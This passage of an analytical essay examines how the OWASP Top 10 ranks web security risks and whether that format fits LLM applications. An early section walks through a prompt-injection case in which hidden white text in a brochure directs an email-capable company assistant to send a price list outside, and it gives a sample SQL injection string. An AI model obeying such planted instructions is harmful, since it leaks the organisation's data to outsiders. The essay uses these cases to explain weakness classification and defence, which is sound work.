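# Does a prevalence-ranked top-ten list suit the security risks of LLM applications?

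## What a ranked list of weaknesses measures

The OWASP Top 10 ranks the most serious kinds of security risk in web applications. Its publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), by its own account began in December 2001 and became a US non-profit foundation in 2004. The first list came out in 2003. The eighth and current edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), puts broken access control (users reaching data or functions that should be closed to them) first, security misconfiguration second and injection fifth.

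Since 2023 OWASP has also published a list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. These applications send text to a model and use its output, and some let the model call tools such as email or a database. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Like the web list, it has ten categories in rank order. That form suits LLM applications only if someone can count and compare their weaknesses, and judging whether anyone can requires understanding exactly what the web list counts.

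OWASP describes the web list as an awareness document for developers, but people also use it in other ways. Gisela Hinojosa, quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), uses it to train penetration testers (people paid to attack a system to find its flaws), to design tests and to help organisations set priorities. NHS Digital's *OWASP top 10 vulnerabilities*, guidance for health-service bodies in England, recommends the list as a starting point for protecting web applications. OWASP (2013) listed the payment card industry's security standard and the US Federal Trade Commission among those that refer to it. OWASP's mission also covers organisations that acquire software, and a buyer can write the list into a contract as a minimum requirement.

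Andrew van der Stock, who wrote the 2007 edition of the OWASP Top Ten, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that he had warned readers in its opening pages not to treat it as a standard, but that they did so anyway. OWASP now calls the list the "bare minimum" for coding standards and penetration tests, and refers anyone who needs a verifiable standard to a longer document.

Rank order matters because security budgets are limited. OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology, a separate guide to scoring individual flaws, advises fixing the most severe risks first and uses business risk to justify the investment. A published ranking gives security teams a ready-made order of priority. *OWASP Top Ten 2025* (2026), by the security vendor Reflectiz, says that the list helps teams allocate resources and often serves as a baseline for audits. The evidence that rank itself affects spending is mostly testimony of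 this kind, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Weakness classes, vulnerabilities and incidents

Suppose a web shop lets customers look up their orders. The page builds a command in SQL, the language most databases use, by pasting in whatever the visitor types: `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '...'`. If a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark in the input closes the quotation early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command. The condition is then true for every row, so the database returns everybody's orders.

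SQL injection is a weakness class, a type of flaw that any number of developers can introduce independently. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a numbered catalogue of such types called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which SQL injection is CWE-89. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The faulty order page in this one shop is a vulnerability. If the shop's software is a product that others use too, and somebody discloses the flaw, it can receive an entry in a second catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which records individual flaws in specific products. MITRE has run CVE since 1999, according to Rijo (2026) in *CVE*.

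An incident occurs when somebody exploits a vulnerability, for example by downloading the order table. A vulnerability can exist for years without causing an incident. According to the engineering association IEEE, harm also requires an attacker able to exploit the flaw and a way to reach it.

The LLM example has the same three levels. Suppose a company's assistant answers staff questions by retrieving documents and adding them to the model's input, and can also send email. An outsider submits a supplier brochure containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the latest price list to an outside address. When an employee asks about the brochure, the model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the brochure as one run of text, and may follow the hidden instruction. The weakness class is prompt injection, in which text that reaches a model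 makes it depart from what the developer intended. The vulnerability is that this assistant passes untrusted documents to a model that can send email without a check. The incident occurs when the price list leaves the company.

In both cases, what should be data acts as an instruction. But SQL has a fixed grammar, and a developer can send the command and the customer's input to the database separately, so the input can never become a command. A tester can then repeat the attack and confirm that it fails. An LLM receives both instructions and documents as text, with no equally firm boundary between them. Developers can make an injection less likely to work, or take away the email tool. An injection in the same brochure may still succeed on one run and fail on the next, so it is harder to give a yes-or-no answer on whether the application has the weakness.

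### Risk, and three things called prevalence

OWASP's rating guide defines risk in the standard way, as likelihood times impact, where impact is the damage done when someone exploits a weakness. In its worked example, a tester scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9, including the attackers' skill and how easy the flaw is to find. They average 4.375, a medium likelihood. The technical impact averages 7.25, which is high and, combined with the medium likelihood, gives a high severity. But the business impact averages only 2.25, and using it in place of the technical impact reduces the severity to low. The same flaw could have a very different severity at another company.

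The eight factors don't include how common the flaw is elsewhere, and they don't need to, since the tester has already found it. Prevalence becomes a factor only when someone rates a whole class of flaws for readers whose applications nobody has examined. MITRE's *CWSS v1.0*, a scoring scheme for weaknesses, warns that such general scores can differ a lot from the score of an individual flaw in a program.

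List-makers often base their impact ratings on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, with sub-scores for exploitability and impact. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". In its vulnerability database, NIST scores only a flaw's innate features, not current threats or the circumstances of the organisation running the software. When a vendor discloses no details, NIST assumes the worst and assigns a 10.

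Prevalence, meaning how common a weakness class is, sounds simpler. In practice the word covers three quantities:

- The number of findings, or frequency. The CWE Top 25, MITRE's own ranking of weaknesses, relies partly on a count of this sort: MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) drew on 39,080 CVE records from a single year.
- The share of tested applications that have at least one instance. OWASP (2021) called this the incidence rate, a confusing name, because no incident enters into it.
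- The number of recorded incidents, which the latest LLM list uses to weight a vote.

The figures in the following table are invented. Suppose testers examine 1,000 applications for three weakness classes, then record what happens to the same applications over a year.

| Weakness class | Findings | Applications affected | Incidents | Average loss per incident | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
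| A | 9,000 (1st) | 60 (3rd) | 12 (2nd) | $50,000 | $600,000 (2nd) |
| B | 1,200 (2nd) | 240 (1st) | 5 (3rd) | $200,000 | $1,000,000 (1st) |
| C | 300 (3rd) | 90 (2nd) | 30 (1st) | $10,000 | $300,000 (3rd) |

Class A might be a mistake in a page template, which a scanner reports separately for every page, 150 times per affected application. Class B is widespread but hard to exploit, and a successful attack is ruinous. Attackers favor class C because it is easy to exploit, though they gain little from it. Ranking the classes by number of findings, affected applications or attacks gives three different orders, and ranking them by total loss gives a fourth.

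A little arithmetic explains why. If each incident strikes a different application, the expected loss per application from a weakness class is

P(present) × P(exploited, given that it is present) × average loss.

For class B that is 0.24 × 1/48 × $200,000, or $1,000. The share of applications affected estimates only the first factor. The number of incidents divided by the number of applications estimates the product of the first two. The number of findings estimates none of them. Including impact does not correct for a poor choice of measure, because multiplying the average loss by findings instead of incidents ranks class A first.

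Real weaknesses also vary in both frequency and impact. OWASP's injection category includes cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. OWASP contrasts this common and usually less damaging weakness with SQL injection, which it calls low in frequency and high in impact.

The counts can differ widely even for one product. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes a medical records system that gained more than 100 CVE records in November 2026, some for SQL injection. The security firm VulnCheck put decoy copies online in seven countries and recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws over 23 days. Yet none of the product's flaws appeared in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. OpenEMR therefore adds more than 100 to a count of CVE records, one to a count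 of affected products and nothing to a count of CISA's entries. The number of attacks does not measure how many clinics lost data, because the attacks hit decoys.

OWASP has ranked the weaknesses in its web list by risk since the 2010 edition. For the 2025 edition, it asked contributors, mostly security companies, how many applications they had tested and how many had at least one instance of each weakness. It combined those shares with CVSS sub-scores from CVE records and used a survey of practitioners to choose two of the ten categories. None of these inputs is a count of attacks or breaches, and attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to a VulnCheck estimate reported in Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Many readers still assume that the list ranks what attackers do most, and Security Innovation's *OWASP Top Ten*, a vendor's guide, wrongly says that it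 reflects "the frequency of the attacks". NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by a firm of penetration testers, comes closer in describing the list as the "10 most prevalent issues", though OWASP does not rank by prevalence alone.

### What a prevalence ranking needs

A list's order is meaningful only under certain conditions, whichever measure the list uses. Those conditions can be framed as four questions about each group of lists, taking first the web lists, then the CWE Top 25 and then the LLM lists.

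- Are the categories stable? A finding should belong to one class, and the class should keep its boundaries from one edition to the next. OWASP concedes that ten categories without overlap are practically impossible. In 2025 it also folded server-side request forgery (tricking a server into sending requests on an attacker's behalf), a separate entry in 2021, into broken access control, so the top category no longer covers quite what it did. MITRE has met the same difficulty. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced that version 5.0 of the CWE catalogue would add a formal way to record that two weaknesses overlap.

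- Are the counts comparable? OWASP ignores the number of findings because a human tester tends to list a repeated flaw once, while an automated tool lists every instance. Counts of exploited flaws have a similar problem. For the first eight months of 2026, Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 vulnerabilities that Google's researchers found to have been both disclosed and exploited in that period. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 674 for the same months, because it counts every flaw that any of several catalogues newly listed as exploited, whatever its age.

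- Is there a known denominator? That is the number of systems or uses against which to compare a count. OWASP has one, the number of applications tested. CVE records have none, since nobody knows how much software exists or how hard people have searched it. By November 13, 2026 VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for the year, against 48,150 in the whole of 2025 by another tracker's count. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching, and Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations may now issue CVE numbers. Software need not have become any worse for the count to double.

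- Will the data stay valid until the next edition? The web list appears every three or four years, and OWASP says that turning a newly discovered weakness into a test that works at scale can itself take years. That delay matters less where the technology changes slowly. Google's researchers found that AI is already changing which types of vulnerability people discover, as well as how fast. An LLM application has a further way to outrun its test results: when the provider updates the underlying model, an attack that failed last month may work, or the reverse, though nobody has touched the application's own code.

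## The OWASP web list up to 2017: prevalence as one part of a risk score

The first OWASP web lists came from expert judgement. When the list came out in January 2003, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (Williams, 2003) quoted the project's chair as saying that the list was meant to "capture our collective wisdom". Jeff Williams headed Aspect Security, the application security firm that led work on the list until 2017.

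For the second edition, OWASP (2004) looked for figures and found "no reliable sources of statistics". It grouped flaws that were closely related, had similar remedies and often occurred in typical applications, then picked ten groups. It numbered them A1 to A10 in no particular order because it thought it almost impossible to work out which carried the most risk overall. A later OWASP wiki page, *Top 10 2013/ProjectMethodology* (2013), says instead that the 2003 list started from MITRE's CVE data. The 2004 account is probably right, because it is much closer to the events and because Williams himself, in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7"* (2017), called the first list "just anecdotal".

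The 2007 edition was the first to use counts. OWASP drew its ten web categories from MITRE's tally of vulnerability types in the 2006 CVE records. Cross-site scripting, injection and malicious file execution ranked first, second and third in both the tally and OWASP's list. Further down, OWASP departed from the data, placing cross-site request forgery (CSRF) fifth although it ranked 36th in the tally. In a CSRF attack, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request to another site, for example to transfer money. OWASP left out denial of service (17th in the tally) and insecure configuration (29th) because they ranked too low.

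OWASP's defence was that CSRF was dangerous and more prevalent than the tally indicated. That was plausible because CVE records, according to WASC's *Web Application Security Statistics Project 2007* (2007), describe flaws in open-source and commercial products, not in the custom applications that organisations write for themselves. MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* drew on 95% of CVE's primary data sources for 2006, but it could not count flaws in software that never gets a CVE record. OWASP also conceded that its method favoured whatever security researchers happened to discover.

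A reader soon objected on OWASP's *Talk:Top 10 2007* (2007) that the list followed no consistent criterion. The reader argued that items 4 and 10 were both access control failures and would come first if combined. Williams replied that OWASP had split them on purpose so that developers would deal with both, and that anyone who disputed what was most common should "show us the data or leave it alone". The published ranks of the two items, 5th and 14th, couldn't settle the matter because ranks can't be added. OWASP merged the two items again in 2017.

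### From common flaws to risks

In 2010 OWASP stopped relying solely on frequency and began to estimate risk. The formula, set out in OWASP's *Top 10 2010-Notes About Risk* (2010), has four factors:

risk = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) / 3 × technical impact

Prevalence here is the likelihood that an application has the weakness. Detectability is how easily an attacker can find it, and exploitability is how easily the attacker can then use it. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 3. OWASP based the prevalence score on data averaged across four contributors, including MITRE, and used professional opinion to score the other three factors.

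In the 2010 and 2013 editions, a lower score meant a higher risk. OWASP rated cross-site scripting 2 for exploitability, 1 for detectability and 2 for impact. Because it was so widespread, OWASP gave it a prevalence of 0, a value outside the scale that no other category received. Its risk score was therefore (2 + 0 + 1)/3 × 2 = 2. OWASP's published ratings for injection give (1 + 2 + 2)/3 × 1 = 1.67, so injection overtook cross-site scripting at the top of the list despite the special prevalence rating.

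OWASP also dropped information leakage, such as error messages that reveal how a program works. It called the problem extremely prevalent but said its impact was typically minimal. It dropped malicious file execution too, partly because applications written in PHP had inflated its prevalence in 2007.

The 2013 edition kept the formula and used eight datasets from seven firms, covering more than 500,000 vulnerabilities. OWASP ranked the weaknesses within each supplier's data and then combined the ranks. This prevents a supplier with a huge dataset from dominating the result, but it ignores the size of the gaps between weaknesses. Broken authentication, meaning flaws in how an application checks who its users are, rose to second, swapping places with cross-site scripting. OWASP thought this was probably because testers were looking harder at authentication, not because the flaws had become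 more common.

### The dispute over the 2017 draft

In April 2017 Williams and his co-author Dave Wichers released a draft for public comment. It drew on 11 large datasets covering more than 50,000 applications and proposed two new categories. The first was "underprotected APIs", the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The second, numbered A7, was "insufficient attack protection". OWASP argued that most applications lacked even a basic ability to detect, prevent and respond to attacks.

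By then Williams was chief technology officer of Contrast Security, a vendor of runtime application self-protection (RASP), software that runs inside an application and blocks attacks. A blog post, *OWASP Top10 2017 draft released* (2017), attributed the controversy to lobbying by Contrast, which sold a remedy for A7. Infosec Institute's *OWASP top 10 A7* also saw an uncomfortable conflict of interest. Johansson's talk *OWASP Top 10 2017* (2018), which used van der Stock's material, summarized the complaint about both new categories as "failure to buy a tool".

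Williams answered that the call for data had been open to everyone and that more than 20 vendors sold RASP. Williams also thought that Contrast and Aspect gained far more from older entries such as SQL injection. Critics had made a similar accusation in 2013, when the list added a category for components with known vulnerabilities. A senior member of the foundation's staff wrote in OWASP (2017) that they saw no breach of the foundation's rules and that the data behind the draft was public.

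The evidence of improper influence is circumstantial. Williams helped to write the list, and his employer, Contrast, stood to gain. But his reply doesn't resolve the conflict of interest. Contrast would have profited from SQL injection's place on the list whoever wrote it, whereas A7 was a new entry that one of Contrast's executives had helped to add.

Other critics objected to the category itself rather than to anyone's motives. John Steven, a security specialist, objected to mixing vulnerabilities with controls, the defences against them. Waratek, a RASP vendor that could have expected to benefit from A7, also wanted it removed, because lacking a product or process "is not a vulnerability in the classic sense". It asked for a risk that somebody could define and quantify. Williams answered such objections by saying that a missing defence might well count as a vulnerability, depending on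 what people expect of their code. He also cited CSRF as a precedent for acting on a problem early. The precedent is fair on procedure, since OWASP had added CSRF on judgement too. But a tester can show that a particular application has a CSRF flaw, while whether protection is "insufficient" depends on how much somebody thinks is enough.

In late May Wichers and Williams handed the project to Andrew van der Stock, who added Neil Smithline, Torsten Gigler and Brian Glas as co-leaders. At a summit in London in June, OWASP agreed that the list should always have at least two unrelated leaders and that changes should be discussed in public. The new team also limited the role of judgement in choosing categories. OWASP (2017) reserved eight places for categories supported by data and two for the results of a survey in its August plan, and reopened the call for data until September 18.

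More than 40 organisations sent data. OWASP could use 23 of the submissions, covering about 114,000 applications, because many of the others counted only findings. The survey drew 516 responses. Each respondent ranked four candidate categories, and the five highest scores were these:

| Survey candidate | Score | What OWASP did with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure of private information | 748 | Placed it under sensitive data exposure |
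| Cryptographic failures | 584 | Placed it under sensitive data exposure |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | 514 | Added it as eighth |
| Authorisation bypass | 493 | Placed it under broken access control |
| Insufficient logging and monitoring | 440 | Added it as tenth |

Deserialization turns stored or transmitted data back into objects a program can use, and an attacker who controls the data may be able to run code. The survey's third and fifth choices took the two places because OWASP judged that existing categories already covered the others. OWASP dropped both disputed proposals, though part of A7 survived in the tenth category, which covers whether an organisation would notice an attack. Van der Stock acknowledged that many people regard this category, too, as a missing control rather than a weakness.

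### The 2017 scores

OWASP kept the formula but reversed the scale, so that 3 became the worst score. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) has the ratings for all ten categories:

| Category | Exploitability | Prevalence | Detectability | Impact | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Injection | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 2. Broken authentication | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7.0 |
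| 3. Sensitive data exposure | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 4. XML external entities | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 5. Broken access control | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6.0 |
| 6. Security misconfiguration | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 7. Cross-site scripting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 8. Insecure deserialization | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 9. Vulnerable components | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 10. Insufficient logging and monitoring | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 |

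Injection scores (3 + 2 + 3)/3 × 3 = 8.0, and cross-site scripting scores (3 + 3 + 3)/3 × 2 = 6.0. Cross-site scripting is more widespread and rates at least as high as injection on every likelihood factor, yet it ranks six places lower because its impact rating is lower. Different prevalence ratings could not have closed the gap, since cross-site scripting already has the maximum and injection would still score 7.0 if it were uncommon. If OWASP had rated the impact of cross-site scripting severe instead of moderate, it would have scored 9.0 and come first.

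Across the list as a whole, too, prevalence had little influence on rank. A one-step change in the prevalence rating moves a score by at most one point. Four of the top five categories have the lower prevalence rating, 2, while four of the bottom five have the higher one. Prevalence had more influence on which categories made the list. CSRF, which testers now found in only 5% of applications, was dropped, as were unvalidated redirects (links that an attacker can use to send visitors to a malicious site), which were found in about 8%.

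OWASP has given two accounts of where the other three scores came from. *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (OWASP, 2017) says that OWASP calculated them from CVE records. In the release announcement (OWASP, 2017), van der Stock recalled rating the list in a meeting of about five hours and called everything except prevalence "our best judgement". The leaders may have consulted the records and then settled the scores by discussion. In either case, the scores for three of the four factors did not come from the 114,000 tested applications.

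Each factor has only three possible values, so one such judgement can matter a good deal. In the April draft, OWASP rated the detectability of injection as average, which would have given injection a score of 7.0 and tied it with the next three categories. In the final edition OWASP changed the rating to easy, and injection alone had the highest score. The final table still has two three-way ties, which the formula cannot break.

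Multiplying such scores can also make the order of two weaknesses depend on which end of the scale is called 1. Take a hypothetical weakness with severe impact, a prevalence of 2, and 1 for both exploitability and detectability. On the 2017 scale it scores 4.0 and ranks below vulnerable components, which score 4.7. With the same ratings converted to the reversed scale of 2010 and 2013, where low numbers are worse, it scores 2.67 and ranks above vulnerable components, which score 3.33.

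MITRE warned about lists that use general scores and named the OWASP Top Ten as one of them. OWASP accepted the limitation, replying that a list for everybody has to be general and that organisations must assess their own risk. The new leaders had planned in August to adopt MITRE's scoring scheme for weaknesses, but the final edition kept the three-point ratings.

A different criticism concerned the prevalence data, which over-represented flaws that suit automated scanners. Glas had examined the first draft's data in two blog posts before joining the project, where he worked on how to stop automated findings from swamping manual ones. OWASP responded with the incidence rate, which later editions developed further. This rate corrects for repeated findings, but not for flaws that scanners miss. OWASP admitted that it had little data on authorisation flaws and was glad to see them rank high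 in the survey. XML external entities, a flaw in how programs read XML files, entered the list mainly because of data from source-code analysis tools.

### A list for awareness used as a standard

People treated the list as a standard almost from the start. In the 2003 press release, Stephen Christey, the editor of CVE at MITRE, welcomed it as a way for customers to hold vendors to a minimum set of expectations. That December, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission, quoted by OWASP (2004), recommended it to businesses that felt overwhelmed by new vulnerabilities. According to MITRE, version 1.1 of the payment card industry's standard made the 2004 list a requirement for compliance, so merchants had to address ten categories that OWASP had chosen without reliable statistics and had declined to rank.

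OWASP's position on using the list as a standard shifted over time. OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004) urged all companies to adopt the list and start ensuring that their applications contained none of its flaws. The 2007 edition included van der Stock's warning and asked readers to talk to OWASP before adopting the list as a policy or standard. By 2017 OWASP had accepted that the list was the "de facto application security standard" and had written its advice in a testable form to help people use it that way. It recommended its longer Application Security Verification Standard for stricter needs.

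Despite the list's testable wording, the makers of ZAP, a free security scanner, warned that nobody can fully automate the tests for some of the 2017 risks. They said that vendors who claim their tools cover the whole list are being "economical with the truth".

When the list serves as a compliance requirement, whether a risk makes the top ten matters more than its rank within it. Unvalidated redirects still affected about one application in twelve when they dropped off the list. OWASP told readers not to stop at ten and named eight further risks to consider, including unvalidated redirects and CSRF, but an auditor who covers only the ten categories will not check for either.

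The list's use as a standard also slows its revision. OWASP said in 2013 that it published only every three years partly because many organisations and tools align themselves with the list and would have to repeat that work every year if it were annual.

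## The OWASP web lists of 2021 and 2025: tested applications plus a survey

For the 2021 edition OWASP kept eight places for data and two for a survey, but changed how it estimated risk. Instead of scoring exploitability and impact largely by discussion, the leaders now took averages from CVE records, and they stopped scoring detectability. They used much the same method in 2025, with far more data:

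| | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications tested | over 500,000 | over 2.8 million |
| CWEs in the test data | almost 400 | 589 |
| CVE records linked to a CWE | 125,000 | about 175,000 |
| Average number of CWEs per category | 19.6 | 25 |

For the 2025 edition, OWASP extracted nearly 220,000 CVE records and counted about 175,000 with a link to a CWE. Only the linked records can contribute to a category's scores. Secondary accounts disagree on how many records the edition used, with some giving 175,000 and others 220,000.

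### From test results to incidence rates

The process starts with a public call for data. For 2025, OWASP required only a time period, the number of applications tested, and the number in which testers found each CWE. Contributors could add details such as the programming language, the industry, and whether the same application appeared more than once. Most contributors sell scanning tools or penetration tests, or run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers to report flaws.

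The 2017 form listed about 30 CWEs, with a field for any others. Contributors rarely added to the list, so the leaders mainly learned how common the weaknesses they already suspected were. Contrast Security also regretted the narrow range, which had probably kept other types of vulnerability out of the 2017 categories. Since 2021 OWASP has accepted any CWE and merged closely related ones, because two testers may file the same flaw under different numbers.

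The next measure is the incidence rate of each weakness, the share of tested applications with at least one instance. OWASP first used this rate in 2017 and gave its full reasons in *A00:2021*, the introduction to the 2021 edition. A tool can report thousands of instances of cross-site scripting in one application, while a person typically stops after three or four. OWASP thinks this is a large part of why cross-site scripting ranked so high in many lists. It also argues that the incidence rate is closer to risk, since an attacker needs only one instance.

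In an invented example, a scanner tests 1,000 applications and human testers examine another 100. One application has a faulty page template, and the scanner reports 4,000 instances of cross-site scripting for it.

| | Cross-site scripting | Missing access check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner (1,000 applications) | 50 affected, 4,196 findings | 80 affected, 80 findings |
| Human testers (100 applications) | 10 affected, 30 findings | 30 affected, 30 findings |
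| Combined findings | 4,226 | 110 |
| Combined incidence rate | 60/1,100 = 5.5% | 110/1,100 = 10% |

Cross-site scripting is 38 times as common as the missing access check by number of findings, but about half as common by incidence rate, because the application with 4,000 findings counts only once. If that application's developers repair the template, the number of cross-site scripting findings falls by 95%, while the incidence rate falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

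Flaws that the scanner misses still lower the rate. In the example, human testers found the missing check in 30% of applications and the scanner in only 8%. The combined rate is 10%, close to the scanner's, because the scanner tested ten times as many applications. The gap between 30% and 8% is plausible because testing access control requires knowing who should be able to do what, which NVISO says is often hard even for an outside human tester to find out.

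### From weaknesses to categories

OWASP then sorts the CWEs into categories. For 2025, the leaders spent several months on this and "had to stop at some point". Where possible, they grouped weaknesses by root cause, such as misconfiguration, rather than symptom, such as exposed data, because developers can tell from a root cause what to fix. The ten categories contain 248 CWEs, and the leaders capped each category at 40.

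NVISO objects that the categories have grown broader. By its count, OWASP has added 12 categories over the list's history and removed only seven, merging others to make room, and half of the current ones cover more than 30 CWEs. OWASP says it doesn't list ten individual CWEs because some don't exist in every programming language and several can describe one common flaw. Those are good reasons for a teaching document, but broader categories make it harder to tell how common each one is.

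For broken access control, OWASP gives an average incidence rate of 3.74% and a maximum of 20.15% in its score table. (The introduction has 3.73%.) The introduction explains the average as the share of applications with one or more of the category's 40 CWEs, but the other published figures suggest that this is wrong. On average, contributors tested 42.93% of the applications for each of these CWEs. If 3.74% is the average rate for a single CWE, the expected number of occurrences is

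40 × 42.93% × 2.8 million × 3.74% ≈ 1.80 million.

OWASP's published total for access control is 1,839,701 occurrences, each meaning one application with one of the CWEs. The same calculation for security misconfiguration gives about 704,000, and the published total is 719,084. If only 3.74% of applications had any access control weakness, the 1.84 million occurrences would all be in about 105,000 applications, an average of more than 17 different CWEs each.

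So 3.74% is almost certainly the average for one CWE, and the share of applications with any kind of broken access control must be higher. Nobody can calculate that share from the data OWASP requires, because contributors report a separate total for each CWE. If 10 applications in 100 have one weakness and 10 have another, between 10 and 20 have at least one. For broken access control, the share could be anything from roughly 20%, the highest rate for a single CWE, to nearly all applications.

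OWASP has also stated that 100% of the applications tested had some form of broken access control, a figure that Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* called "truly astounding". OWASP probably confused the share of applications tested for the flaw with the share that had it. In 2021 it wrote that contributors had tested 94% of applications for some form of broken access control, and the maximum coverage in *A01:2021*, that year's page on the category, was 94.55%. In 2025 the maximum coverage was 100%.

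An average over CWEs also depends on how finely OWASP divides a category. Suppose a category has five CWEs with an average rate of 6%. Adding a sixth that testers never find reduces the average to 5%, although no application is safer. Total occurrences have the opposite bias, since a category with more CWEs tends to have a higher total.

### Exploitability and impact from CVE records

For the other half of the risk estimate, OWASP groups CVE records by CWE and averages their CVSS sub-scores, combining two versions of the system:

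average score = share with v3 × average v3 score + remaining share × average v2 score

OWASP then assigns these averages to the CWEs in the test data. It left out CVSS v4, the newest version, because v4's scoring no longer yields the two sub-scores easily.

OWASP found that impact scores were almost a point and a half higher on average in CVSS v3 than in v2, and exploitability scores nearly half a point lower. Unless OWASP's normalisation removes the difference in impact scores, a weakness whose CVE records are mostly old will appear less damaging than an equally serious one with newer records.

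Comparing editions is even harder. The average impact score for broken access control fell from 5.93 in 2021 to 3.84 in 2025, but the flaw probably didn't become a third less damaging. OWASP had added CWEs to the category and thousands of CVE records to the calculation, and it may have changed the scoring scale.

The estimate's incidence rates and severity scores also describe different kinds of software. The incidence rates come largely from custom applications, as Tanya Janca, who joined the project's leaders for the 2025 edition, explained in an interview for Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026). The severity scores come from CVE records, which mostly concern products that many organisations use. A missing access check in a widely used content management system might be more or less damaging than one in a company's own billing page, and OWASP's data can't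 show which.

For the 2025 edition, OWASP planned to give the 20 to 30 leading CWEs base scores under MITRE's scoring scheme for weaknesses, which it had also planned to adopt in 2017. The published edition uses the CVSS averages instead.

### Eight places from data, two from a survey

In 2021 OWASP chose the eight categories with the highest incidence rates in its data. It filled the other two places with the highest-ranked survey choices that were not already on the list. Server-side request forgery came first in the survey and got a place. Vulnerable and outdated components came second but was already among the eight, so the other place went to the third choice, security logging and monitoring failures.

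The survey lets practitioners vote for weaknesses that tests cannot yet detect, or never will. OWASP says that logging failures "will always be underrepresented in the data", and respondents voted them onto the list again in 2025.

The 2025 rule was looser. OWASP says it ranked 12 categories on the data and let survey respondents promote or highlight two. One was logging, and the other was evidently software supply chain failures. Janca says the data did not fully support that entry, so the team asked the community. But the survey also helped a third category. Brian Glas, a project leader, told SecurityBrief that mishandling of exceptional conditions had been just outside the top ten for several years, until support from both the data and the survey moved it in.

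By Janca's account, a small decision gave that category tenth place. The leaders started with a group called "poor code quality", which Janca rejected because it gave developers nothing specific to fix. When they divided it, two of the resulting groups, mishandling of exceptional conditions and lack of application resilience, were almost exactly tied. Janca argued for the first because correct error handling would also solve most resilience problems, while the reverse was not true. That is a sensible way to choose what to teach, but it compares how much each fix would solve, not how much risk each weakness carries.

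### What decides the order

OWASP publishes no formula for the final order of either edition. For 2021 it says that, after choosing the ten categories, it applied "generalized factors" for exploitability and impact to *help* rank them by risk. For 2025 it calls the CVSS averages the other half of "the risk equation" without printing an equation. The figures for the top four categories in 2025 allow a partial check:

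| Category | Average incidence | Exploitability | Impact | Occurrences | CVE records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Broken access control | 3.74% | 7.04 | 3.84 | 1,839,701 | 32,654 |
| 2. Security misconfiguration | 3.00% | 7.96 | 3.97 | 719,084 | 1,375 |
| 3. Software supply chain failures | 5.72% | 8.17 | 5.23 | 215,248 | 11 |
| 4. Cryptographic failures | 3.80% | 7.23 | 3.90 | 1,665,348 | 2,185 |

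Supply chain failures have the highest average incidence, exploitability and impact. Cryptographic failures, such as weak or missing encryption, score slightly higher than broken access control on all three. Any formula that used only these averages, with higher values meaning more risk, would therefore rank supply chain failures first and cryptographic failures above broken access control. For example, multiplying the averages gives 244 for supply chain failures, 107 for cryptographic failures, 101 for broken access control and 95 for misconfiguration.

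Ranking by occurrences puts broken access control first, as OWASP does. But it would also put injection, with more than 1.4 million occurrences, and authentication failures, with more than a million, above misconfiguration, while OWASP ranks them below it, at fifth and seventh. Some combination of the columns might reproduce the published order, but OWASP states no such rule, so the most likely explanation is that the leaders looked at the figures and then used their judgement, as they had in 2017.

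The rise of security misconfiguration from fifth to second is also hard to derive from the numbers. OWASP says misconfigurations were more prevalent in the data for this edition, but the published incidence figures don't support that. The category's average incidence rate fell from 4.5% in 2021 to 3.00% in 2025. Its occurrences rose about three and a half times, while the number of applications rose more than five times. The lower rate doesn't prove that misconfiguration has become rarer, because different contributors and a different set of CWEs could account for it.

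In its annual report, OWASP (2025) says the list helps people focus limited effort on the issues with "the greatest real-world impact". CVSS impact scores only roughly measure this impact, because they rate how bad a flaw could be rather than the losses it caused.

### Software supply chain failures as a test case

A software supply chain is everything that goes into building and delivering a program, including third-party components, developers' tools and the servers that distribute updates. The supply chain category replaced vulnerable and outdated components, which covered only part of this. It is a good test of the common complaint that the OWASP list favours frequent weaknesses over damaging ones. OWASP placed it third, although it has the fewest occurrences of the ten categories, and its average exploitability and impact scores are the highest.

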